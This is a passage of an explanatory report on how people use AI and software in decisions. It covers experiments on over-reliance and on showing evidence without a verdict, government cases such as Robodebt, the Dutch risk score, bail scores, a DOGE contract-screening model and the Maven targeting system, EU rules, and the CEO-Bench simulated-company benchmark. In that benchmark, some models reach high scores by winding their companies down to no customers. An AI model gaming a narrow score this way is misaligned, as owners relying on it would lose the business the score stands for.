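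Miller calls the Prudence design evaluative AI. He argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, so they look for reasons to accept or reject it instead of comparing it with others. Explaining the recommendation helps little if the user disagrees, because she still hasn't seen the case for the option she prefers. He intends the design for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. The maternity closure fits that description well. But a show of hands only measures what people like, and Miller cites experiments in which people disliked the procedures that reduced over-reliance most.

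### Tests of evidence without a verdict

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, had 302 people judge whether each of 12 houses was low, medium or high in price. One group saw an AI's answer and the evidence behind it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges but no answer. A third saw the evidence behind the AI's answer but not the answer. The AI was wrong about half of the houses.

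| What people saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | Chose another answer when the AI was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and the evidence behind it | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Only the evidence behind the hidden answer | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence on all three price ranges | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a person states and the truth (1 or 0), so a lower score is better. Hiding the AI's answer was enough to reduce over-reliance, but people then ignored much of its good advice. Showing the evidence on every option prevented most of that loss.

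An AI that is wrong half the time favours any method that makes people follow it less. Suppose the rates in the table stayed the same with a more accurate AI, and everyone who departed from a wrong answer found the right one. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, evidence on every option would then beat the AI's answer only if

0.206(1 − *p*) > 0.066*p*,

which means that *p* is below about 76 per cent. If only half of those who departed from a wrong answer found the right one, the limit would be about 61 per cent.

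In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people how likely it was that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The AI was right about 75 per cent of the time. The average Brier score, where lower is more accurate, was 0.173 for people who saw only the AI's estimate, 0.185 for those who saw evidence for and against, 0.200 for those with no AI, and 0.230 for those who had to click to see the evidence. These differences could be due to chance, since each person made only four estimates. Evidence also slowed people down, and only 63 per cent of those who had to click for it did so in every round. When people explained their estimates, those without AI mentioned about three facts about the stranger on average, and those with AI mentioned two or fewer. Giving people a list of evidence is meant to make them think, but it may replace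 some of their own thinking.

In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) varied the AI's accuracy. They had 140 people sort news stories into business, entertainment or politics, a task people got right about 80 per cent of the time unaided. When the AI was right 90 per cent of the time, people did better with a verdict than with evidence for and against each category. When it was right 65 per cent of the time, they tended to do better with the evidence, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each version of the experiment had only about 20 people.

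A leader should therefore prefer a verdict when she knows the AI is usually right, and evidence on each option when the AI is often wrong. When she is deciding whether to close a maternity unit, she doesn't know which is the case.

### The confirmation-bias study

Chatbots usually give an answer as soon as someone asks, so a leader will often see both the verdict and the arguments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether arguments for both sides help when people can also see the verdict. They gave 192 people four questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People first guessed alone and were right 55 per cent of the time. Half of them then read a language model's argument for each answer. Everyone then questioned the model freely and gave a final answer.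 Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

| | Without the two arguments | With the two arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Plausible range (95% confidence interval) | 0.65 to 0.73 | 0.69 to 0.77 |
| Compared with the model's own 0.75 | Significantly lower | No significant difference |
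| Brier score | 0.329 | 0.376 |

The first column shows that people who simply talked to the model did worse than they would have by copying its answer.

To test whether the arguments helped, the researchers compared the two groups with each other, as they had planned in advance. They found no significant benefit, either in accuracy or in the probability people gave to the right answer, though a gain of a few points remains possible. The second column doesn't establish that the arguments closed most of the gap, because failing to find a difference from 0.75 doesn't rule one out, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.69.

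When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often than those who had not, by a margin that chance would rarely produce. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and anyone who examines data in enough ways will find some striking patterns by luck. The result therefore justifies a new experiment more than a redesign of a ministry's briefings. It is still plausible, because people who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer, and Recchia and colleagues point to a similar pattern in earlier work that used weak language models as judges.

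Even if the gain is real, it would shrink as models improve. If the whole difference of four percentage points came from the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, the arguments raised accuracy on those questions by 16 points. If a model were right 95 per cent of the time, a 16-point gain on the questions it got wrong would add only 0.8 points overall.

The arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate, raising their Brier score. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who did not see the arguments gave more accurate probabilities because they trusted the model more confidently and it was usually right.

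In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also had a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, and those without 74 per cent. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

### Judging first and forced pauses

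A leader can also commit to a judgement before seeing any advice. Everyone in the experiments by Ma and Recchia did this, so they can't show whether it helps. Le and colleagues review other studies in which people followed fewer wrong recommendations when they judged first. In one study, judging first made people 65 per cent more likely to revise their answers but did not significantly change their accuracy. Radiologists who judged X-rays first used the AI's advice less even though the AI was more accurate, so experts may defend their first view too firmly.

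Another method makes people wait 30 seconds before the AI's answer appears. Miller summarises experiments on several such methods, including having people make their own judgement first. The methods slightly reduced over-reliance but made no significant difference to overall performance.

Judging first also lets people record what they don't know before AI advice makes them less willing to admit it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, paying people for accuracy only partly offset this effect. A director who writes "we need the ambulance records" before opening the AI's analysis is less likely to lose that thought.

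A pause may work better if it comes with a specific question. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some worked out what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort. People thought the what-if question was more helpful. Doing both may have been no better, or even worse. The tasks involved writing, but a plan to close a hospital unit also rests on assumptions that are easy to miss.

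### Devil's advocates and self-criticism

A devil's advocate argues against whatever a person or group currently favours. In the news experiment, Ma and colleagues had the AI play this role by criticising each person's first answer, even when its own answer was the same. This reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and people were reluctant to keep using the AI in this way.

Results from groups are mixed too. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) cites an experiment in which groups found an AI devil's advocate useful for deciding how far to trust another AI. The review *Who Does What?* (2026) reports that an AI devil's advocate aimed mainly at challenging the majority had little effect on how appropriately groups used AI advice. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said the devil's advocate made them feel less alone: "It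 wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another saw no point in the extra effort if the group would reach the same decision anyway. A board might still value a tool that helps a junior director speak up, because that director may know something the others don't.

A simpler method is to ask the model whether it could be wrong. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o about the claim that people with too many options are less likely to choose, or less happy with their choice. Its first answer explained the effect and the evidence for it, but left out an analysis of 50 experiments that had found an average effect of "virtually zero". When Hills asked "could you be wrong?", the model described the controversy over the effect. He repeated each of his examples more than ten times, with similar results.

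The question is easy to ask, and it can bring out evidence a leader wouldn't have known to ask for. But Hills did not measure whether people decided better afterwards. All his examples also began with a flawed or incomplete answer, so it is unclear how often the same question would make a model cast doubt on a sound one.

### When the AI asks the questions

Clarifying questions can improve AI advice, as Ozturk Birim and colleagues found, but they may also make people check it less. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person then saw three prepared answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, someone who needed a lock within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves, then receive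 a plan for self-installation with delivery in two weeks.

People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52 per cent of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39 per cent for the others, but they also accepted more of the correct ones. They felt better understood but reported no more trust in the assistant. When the fault was on a topic the questions had covered, they accepted 60 per cent of faulty answers, compared with 43 per cent when it was elsewhere.

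Zheng and colleagues fixed the number of faults in advance, so the experiment left out the main benefit of clarifying questions, which is better answers. At these acceptance rates, the questions would have to reduce the share of faulty answers by a quarter to keep the number of accepted faults the same, and they may well do so. An organisation could also ask someone who did not answer the questions to review the result.

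### Counterarguments that merely move people

Changing someone's mind is an improvement only if the new view is better. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, studied judgements that have no correct answer. They asked 56 younger and 74 older adults whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley, either by pulling a switch or by pushing a man off a footbridge. Everyone then read an argument by GPT-4o for the opposite view.

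About 32 per cent reversed their judgement about the switch and 37 per cent about the footbridge. Older adults reversed more often (39 and 41 per cent) than younger adults (23 and 32 per cent), but chance could explain that difference. People who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse. The study had no group that reconsidered without a counterargument, or with one written by a person, so some people might have changed their minds anyway.

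The same model talked people out of opposite answers, so it can't have been moving all of them towards a better one. A devil's advocate could do the same to a minister who has to decide how much a family's fifty-minute journey matters. It will argue for whichever she favours less, access or safety. If it changes her mind, she can protect herself by asking for the case against her new view. If that persuades her too, she has learned that she doesn't hold either view firmly, which is a reason to consult the town's residents instead of asking for a third argument.

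### False balance

False balance means presenting two sides as equally strong when they aren't. An AI system asked for three pros and three cons will list three of each even if the evidence strongly favors one side, and a reader may assume that lists of equal length have equally strong support. Lists that people write by hand have the same fault, but a chatbot can always find a third point for the weaker side.

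Le and colleagues avoided this by showing how strong each piece of evidence was. They defined the weight of a fact *x* for a hypothesis *h* as

log [ *P*(*x* given *h*) / *P*(*x* given not *h*) ].

The weight is positive if the fact is more likely when the hypothesis is true. For independent facts, adding the weights is the same as multiplying the ratios. Suppose the minister thinks it equally likely that closing the maternity unit would or would not reduce serious injuries. Three facts are each 1.2 times as likely if it would, which gives 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.7. Two other facts are each 1.2 times as likely if it would not, and a third, that the town's only ambulance is away most nights, is ten times as likely if it would not, which gives 1.2 × 1.2 × 10, or 14.4. Although each side has three facts, the odds are more than eight to one that closing the unit would not reduce injuries.

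Showing how strong the evidence is for each side creates a new risk if the AI gets this wrong. For one house in a follow-up experiment, the evidence pointed strongly to the wrong price range, and everyone who saw the evidence on all three ranges chose that range. Leaving out one side doesn't solve the problem, because one-sided explanations made people follow wrong predictions more often in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. The formula also applies only to facts, not to the minister's weights.

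### The maternity decision, step by step

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that AI help should match the task and the evidence available for checking it. The maternity decision involves questions whose answers can be checked, but also a weighing of aims, which nobody can check. Judging before consulting the AI and seeing evidence on every option have the most support, though that support is modest. Ghosh and colleagues found that combined prompts may not help, which is a reason to keep the procedure short.

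1. Before reading any AI output, the minister writes down which option she favours, how sure she is, how much weight she gives to safety, access and cost, and what she still needs to know.
2. Officials ask the AI for direct answers to questions with checkable answers, such as how many nights the unit had no doctor, and compare them with the rota and the ambulance log.
3. The AI sets out the evidence for and against closing the unit, keeping it and making it midwife-run. It gives a source and an estimated size for each effect, lets the columns differ in length and makes no recommendation.
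4. The minister asks what the analysis assumes. If the case for closure assumes an ambulance at night, an official who did not help to write the request checks whether there is one.
5. She decides, and notes whether a fact or a change in her weights altered her view. If her weights changed, she reads the case against the new ones before signing.

Suppose she began with weights of 0.4 for safety, 0.2 for access and 0.4 for cost, and closing scored 64 against 54 for the midwife-run unit. She then learns from the ambulance log that the town has no cover on most nights. This changes her decision only if it lowers closing's safety score from 60 to below 35, so she can ask her medical advisers whether it does instead of asking the AI for more arguments.

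No published study appears to have tested AI-written lists of pros and cons or SWOT analyses on real executive decisions with known outcomes. The Kenyan trial measured real profits, but its adviser offered suggestions and did not set out both sides. A retail chain could run such a test on decisions it makes often, such as which products to drop, by randomly giving managers either a verdict or the evidence on each option. It would need about 1,250 decisions in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in sound decisions from 70 to 75 per cent.

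## What happened when governments relied on software to decide

Governments rarely run controlled tests of the software they use, but courts, inquiries and journalists have documented several cases in detail. The software in these cases varies widely, from fixed rules that apply a formula people wrote, to statistical scores that estimate a probability from past cases, to language models that read and write text.

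| Case | Software | What it produced | Who made the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Fixed rule | Debts | Often nobody |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Statistical score | Claims to investigate | Tax officials |
| Bail, Dane County in Wisconsin | Statistical score | Risk scores and a recommendation | A judge |
| Veterans' contracts, United States | Language model | Contracts to cancel | Officials |
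| Maven, United States | A mixture | Recommended targets | Military staff |

### Robodebt

Australia calculates working-age benefits for each fortnight from the earnings people report, and the more they earn, the less they receive. From 2015, the government's Robodebt scheme looked for past overpayments by comparing these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. An annual figure doesn't show when somebody earned the money, so the software often divided it by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

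Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars in half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. In this simplified example, the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What averaging assumed | $1,000 | $1,000 |
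| Benefit she received | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | None claimed | $50 |

She reported everything correctly, but the formula makes it look as if she hid 1,000 dollars a fortnight. It gives her a debt of 450 dollars for each of 13 fortnights, or 5,850 dollars in all. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and people on benefits often have irregular work. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the official inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation that averaging works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. He told ANU Reporter that when he noticed the problem in 2017, he thought "they can't possibly have done that".

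People could correct the figures if they still had their payslips, but the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year. Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, but by late 2016 the automated system was sending about that many letters a week.

According to Mortgage Business, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before it ended in November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that averaging as the scheme used it was neither accurate nor lawful. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme was running.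 The government neither appealed these decisions nor changed its practice. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The commission's report of July 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and Prime Minister Albanese repeated those words in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission made 57 recommendations. The Standard reported that one was for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions.

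The government refunded the money it had collected and agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million in compensation. After the commission revealed how much officials had known, the claimants went back to court, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A court approved that deal in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure probably includes the refunded and cancelled debts. In September 2026 parliament passed a law exempting the new payments from tax and benefit income tests. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* puts the number of recipients at about 125,000.

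Robodebt contained no AI, and its software worked as intended. A more capable program given the same instruction would have produced the same false debts. The case is therefore poor evidence about the accuracy of AI, but it shows how long a government can keep an automated process running after lawyers and tribunals have told it the process is wrong.

### A risk score in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials made the decisions, but a risk score influenced which parents they investigated. From 2013 the tax authority used a statistical model to estimate how likely each claim was to contain errors or fraud, and an official reviewed the claims with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that reviewers were not told why a claim had scored highly.

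A high fraud score can seem more incriminating than it is. Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It flags 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about 85 per cent of the flagged claims are honest. An official who doesn't know this and can't see the reasons for the score may start out looking for proof of guilt.

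The software caused only part of the harm. Tax officials often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and for years the courts upheld these demands. This harsh policy would still have ruined families without the score, though not necessarily the same ones. Tens of thousands of families were affected, and some lost their homes. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

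### Bail decisions

The best evidence in favour of statistical scores comes from bail decisions. Soon after an arrest, an American judge has to decide whether to release the defendant until trial, which depends largely on predicting whether the defendant will return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on several hundred thousand New York City cases and compared its predictions with the judges' decisions.

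The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. To address this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although they see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict one releases 80. The researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they can have the model pick the ten it rates riskiest to jail. The model and the strict judge have then each released 80 people, and the researchers can compare how many in each group missed a court date.

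A study of bail decisions estimated that following a model's predictions could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without more missed dates. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. These are large gains in a decision that governments make many thousands of times a year. But the study was a simulation, in which no judge saw the model's predictions. Judges may also have had aims that were not built into the model, such as letting a single parent go home to a child.

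A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, used the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine facts, such as the defendant's age and previous missed court dates. In a randomized trial of nearly 1,900 real cases, the judge received the assessment in some cases and not in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) counts a decision to demand cash bail as correct if the defendant would otherwise have missed court or committed a new crime.

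The random assignment helps with unknown behaviour because both groups should contain about the same share of defendants who would offend or disappear if released without cash bail. If fewer defendants offend or disappear in one group, the judge must have identified more of these defendants there.

The assessment did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the assessment or a language model would have made them worse. A trial of this size could miss a small improvement, and it tested one simple points system in one county, so it doesn't refute the New York result. The machine-learning model in New York may have been better. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people usually gain from AI help when they are better than the software at the task, but the Wisconsin judge, who was better, did not gain.

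As with a board reviewing acquisitions, the kind of error matters as well as the number. A risk score that makes more errors than a judge could still be preferable if it wrongly releases fewer people and a wrongful release is considered much worse than needless bail.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research on pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions and concludes that AI aids have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

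### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Governments often respond to cases like these by requiring a person to review what the software recommends. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may disagree with the software, and some require the official's contribution to be meaningful.

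Green argues that policies requiring human review assume people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong, while the experimental evidence suggests that they mostly can't. People tend to defer to the software, which is known as automation bias, and when they do override it, they often do so in the wrong cases. Requiring human review therefore makes a faulty system look safe and, when something goes wrong, lets the agency and the vendor blame the official who signed off. Green does not conclude that governments should let software decide alone. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that it suits the task and that the planned human oversight works in tests. The public and its representatives should then have a chance to reject it.

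There is field evidence against the first step. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a fault made their software show wrong risk scores for some calls. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They had taken the calls and could look up the family's history, so they knew things that the score did not reflect.

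This suggests that reviewers are most likely to catch errors when they have information of their own. The Dutch officials saw a high score without reasons, so they had little to check it against. Volunteers in most over-reliance experiments also see only what the researchers show them, so those experiments may underestimate what an experienced official can do. But one favourable case does not justify 41 policies, and Green can reply that agencies should have to produce similar evidence for their own staff.

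*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) makes a different objection, that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. An official can also slow a process down, listen to the person affected or justify the result to them. A claimant may value a hearing even if it doesn't make the decision more accurate. Green's evidence doesn't count against these other purposes, but the purposes don't support a policy that promises to catch errors. The paper argues that lawmakers should specify what the human is there to do.

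### Language models in US agencies

In 2025 American officials began using language models in deciding which public services to keep. An engineer from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote one such program at the Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica obtained the code and instructions and reported on them in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025). The program gave a model roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract and asked whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it.

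The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only about $35,000. It was told to assess whether the department's own staff could do the work, but was given no information about those staff. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research.

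The department said that its employees reviewed the contracts before cancelling any, and the engineer said he would never recommend simply following his code's output. Some of the contracts might have ended anyway, so the record doesn't show how many good ones ended because of the model's errors. The reviewers could have checked the contract values against the department's own records in seconds, but judging whether a hospital could manage without a service takes far longer, and the model's output gave them little help with that.

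Other agencies have used AI to write rules. In *Government by AI?* (2026), ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations, which would cut the work from months to weeks or days. The department's chief lawyer told staff that it didn't need perfect rules, only ones that were "good enough". A draft rule usually gets more scrutiny than a cancelled contract, because American law generally requires agencies to publish a proposed rule and respond to comments, and anyone harmed by the final version can challenge it in court. This scrutiny protects the public only if staff understand the draft well enough to answer the comments, and they may not if a model also writes the answers.

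### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States military has used software for far more dangerous decisions. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces the Maven Smart System to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Maven, whose main contractor is the data company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and lets staff plan strikes in one program. It includes image recognition, and *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that the platform also included Anthropic's language model Claude.

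When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces identify priority targets and choose weapons, according to officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. The figure shows how many checks people had to complete, but not how long they spent on each target, because many teams work in parallel and can prepare target lists in advance.

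One of the places hit that day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

Press accounts disagree about how much the software was to blame. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, whose sources were involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, that Maven then recommended it as a target, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report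 that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people rather than AI. Satellite pictures showed that the site had gained new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who relied on outdated information and didn't compare old and new pictures had little reason to doubt that it was military. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

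These accounts may be compatible. If the record was wrong, software that used it correctly would still have recommended the school, so Palantir could be right that nothing malfunctioned. The recommendation could still have caused harm if staff took it as confirmation when it only repeated the outdated record. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy at recognising objects at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, but the reported error was in a database, not in image recognition.

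Outlook India describes the old intelligence, the stale imagery and the reliance on AI as findings of the Pentagon's investigation, but the Pentagon has not published its findings. It opened the inquiry in March, and members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported in October that officials planned to wait until after the November elections to release them. The findings were still secret on 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared, so every account of Maven's role rests on unnamed sources.

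Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decided. He said that without such checks, a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

### European limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. German law, for example, allows tax offices to issue fully automated assessments. When the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and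 contest the decision.

European regulators say a decision is still "solely" automated unless someone with the authority and competence to change the result is meaningfully involved. A clerk who approves everything doesn't meet that test. The SCHUFA ruling went further by treating a score as a decision in itself when a lender relies on it heavily. Had that ruling existed during the Dutch scandal, parents might have argued that the risk score was a decision. But they would have had to show that officials relied heavily on the score when making their decisions, and it only selected claims for review.

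The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many that assess claims for public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Public bodies that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Green's objection applies here, because people who are aware of automation bias may still fail to resist it, and the Act does not require an agency to show that its reviewers catch errors.

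These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the AI Act will probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt. Its definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing an annual income by 26 is such a rule. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, covers automated processing of any kind. Neither law would apply to an army's use of a system like Maven in war, because the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes and the GDPR does not cover national security.

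## Whether an AI can do a chief executive's work

A chief executive makes many kinds of decisions that affect one another, whereas most government software handles only one kind, such as choosing which benefit claims to investigate. Researchers have tested AI systems on some parts of a chief executive's job much more than on others.

| Part of the job | Example | What tests of AI have covered |
|---|---|---|
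| Allocating resources | Dividing a budget between advertising and product development | Simulated companies and very small real ones |
| Long-term planning | Losing money for months to win customers who stay for years | Simulations of up to 500 days |
| Gathering information | Finding out why customers are leaving | Mostly databases and simulated messages |
| Negotiating | Agreeing a price with a large customer | Mostly simulated customers and suppliers |
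| Choosing people | Appointing a finance chief | Shop staff only |
| Representing the firm | Answering to regulators after an accident | Little beyond simulated social media posts |

### Running a simulated company

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), from Princeton University, covers more of these parts than any other test. In it, 16 language models each ran a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and it goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. The score is the cash left at the end. Each simulated week, the model can use 34 tools without limit, for example to set prices, buy advertising, start research projects or search the company's records.

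The customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the model can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a maximum price, and the more the product costs, the better it has to be for them to subscribe. The model can't see these preferences, so it has to infer them from who subscribes, complains or cancels.

The company's cash changes each day according to

*B*ₜ₊₁ = *B*ₜ + *S*ₜ + *A*ₜ − *K*ₜ.

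Here *B*ₜ is the cash on day *t*, *S*ₜ is what subscribers pay that day, *A*ₜ is income from adverts inside the product, and *K*ₜ is the day's costs, including servers, customer support, development and advertising.

The task is difficult because changes in spending affect costs immediately but have other effects later. If the model halves spending on customer support on day 31, costs fall that day, but a customer who paid on day 30 doesn't decide whether to stay until day 60. By then, unhappy customers have also damaged the company's reputation, which reduces the number of new customers. Research projects take days or weeks to finish, and the model receives economic figures only after a delay. Competitors also respond when the company improves its product, which raises customers' expectations by 20 to 50 per cent of the improvement. Improvements aimed at a single group of customers are harder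 for them to copy.

Each model had three runs. The table gives the results for some of the models.

| Player | Bankrupt runs | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | $0 |
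| Rule-based program without AI | – | $15.8 million |

Only the top three models finished above the starting sum. The other 13 lost money even in their best run, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy.

Counting only the best run overstates a model's ability, because a company that appointed an AI would get a single run. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, so its average across all three was about $3.8 million. Three runs are also too few to measure how often it fails, since with two bankruptcies the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 99 per cent.

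The stronger models planned in more detail. Claude Fable 5 wrote code to forecast its cash under different assumptions about how many customers would leave, and was still revising its strategy late in the run. It spent 88 per cent of its development money on improvements for particular groups, compared with 11 per cent for Grok 4.20. Claude Opus 4.7, which ended its best run with about $71,000, switched much earlier to cutting spending and waiting.

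A model could score well even if its company lost every customer. In their best runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had no customers by the middle of the simulation and GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. Winding the business down can be a sensible way to score well because only the final cash counts. At a real company, ending with $11 million in the bank and no customers would amount to closing the business.

Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version, in which no model finished with more money than it started with. They conclude that most models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal. But in Claude Fable 5's best full run, cash had fallen to about $626,000 by day 30 before growing twentyfold, so 50 days may be too short for any investment to pay off, in which case the models' mistake was to invest at all.

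The software around a model also affects how well it performs. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Claude Code and Codex, their makers' own programming tools, than in the simple setup the researchers built. They took fewer actions per simulated day, perhaps because the tools' built-in instructions are meant for software engineering.

### What the rule-based program knew

The program that beat every model follows a few fixed rules. It sets its prices once and targets a single group of customers. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for them and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to them. It matches server capacity to recent use and stops optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. It does no market research and never negotiates.

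But the program had information that the models lacked. Advertising channels work better for some groups than for others, and the program looked up the best one in the simulator's own table, while the models had to work it out from sales records. Chen and colleagues also tried 24 versions of the program and reported the best. They tested all 24 with the same random seed (the number that determines the simulator's chance events) as the models' runs. If 24 strategies differed only by luck, the best would typically score about 1.95 standard deviations above the average, compared with 0.85 for the best of three. A fairer comparison would choose the best version using some seeds and test it on others.

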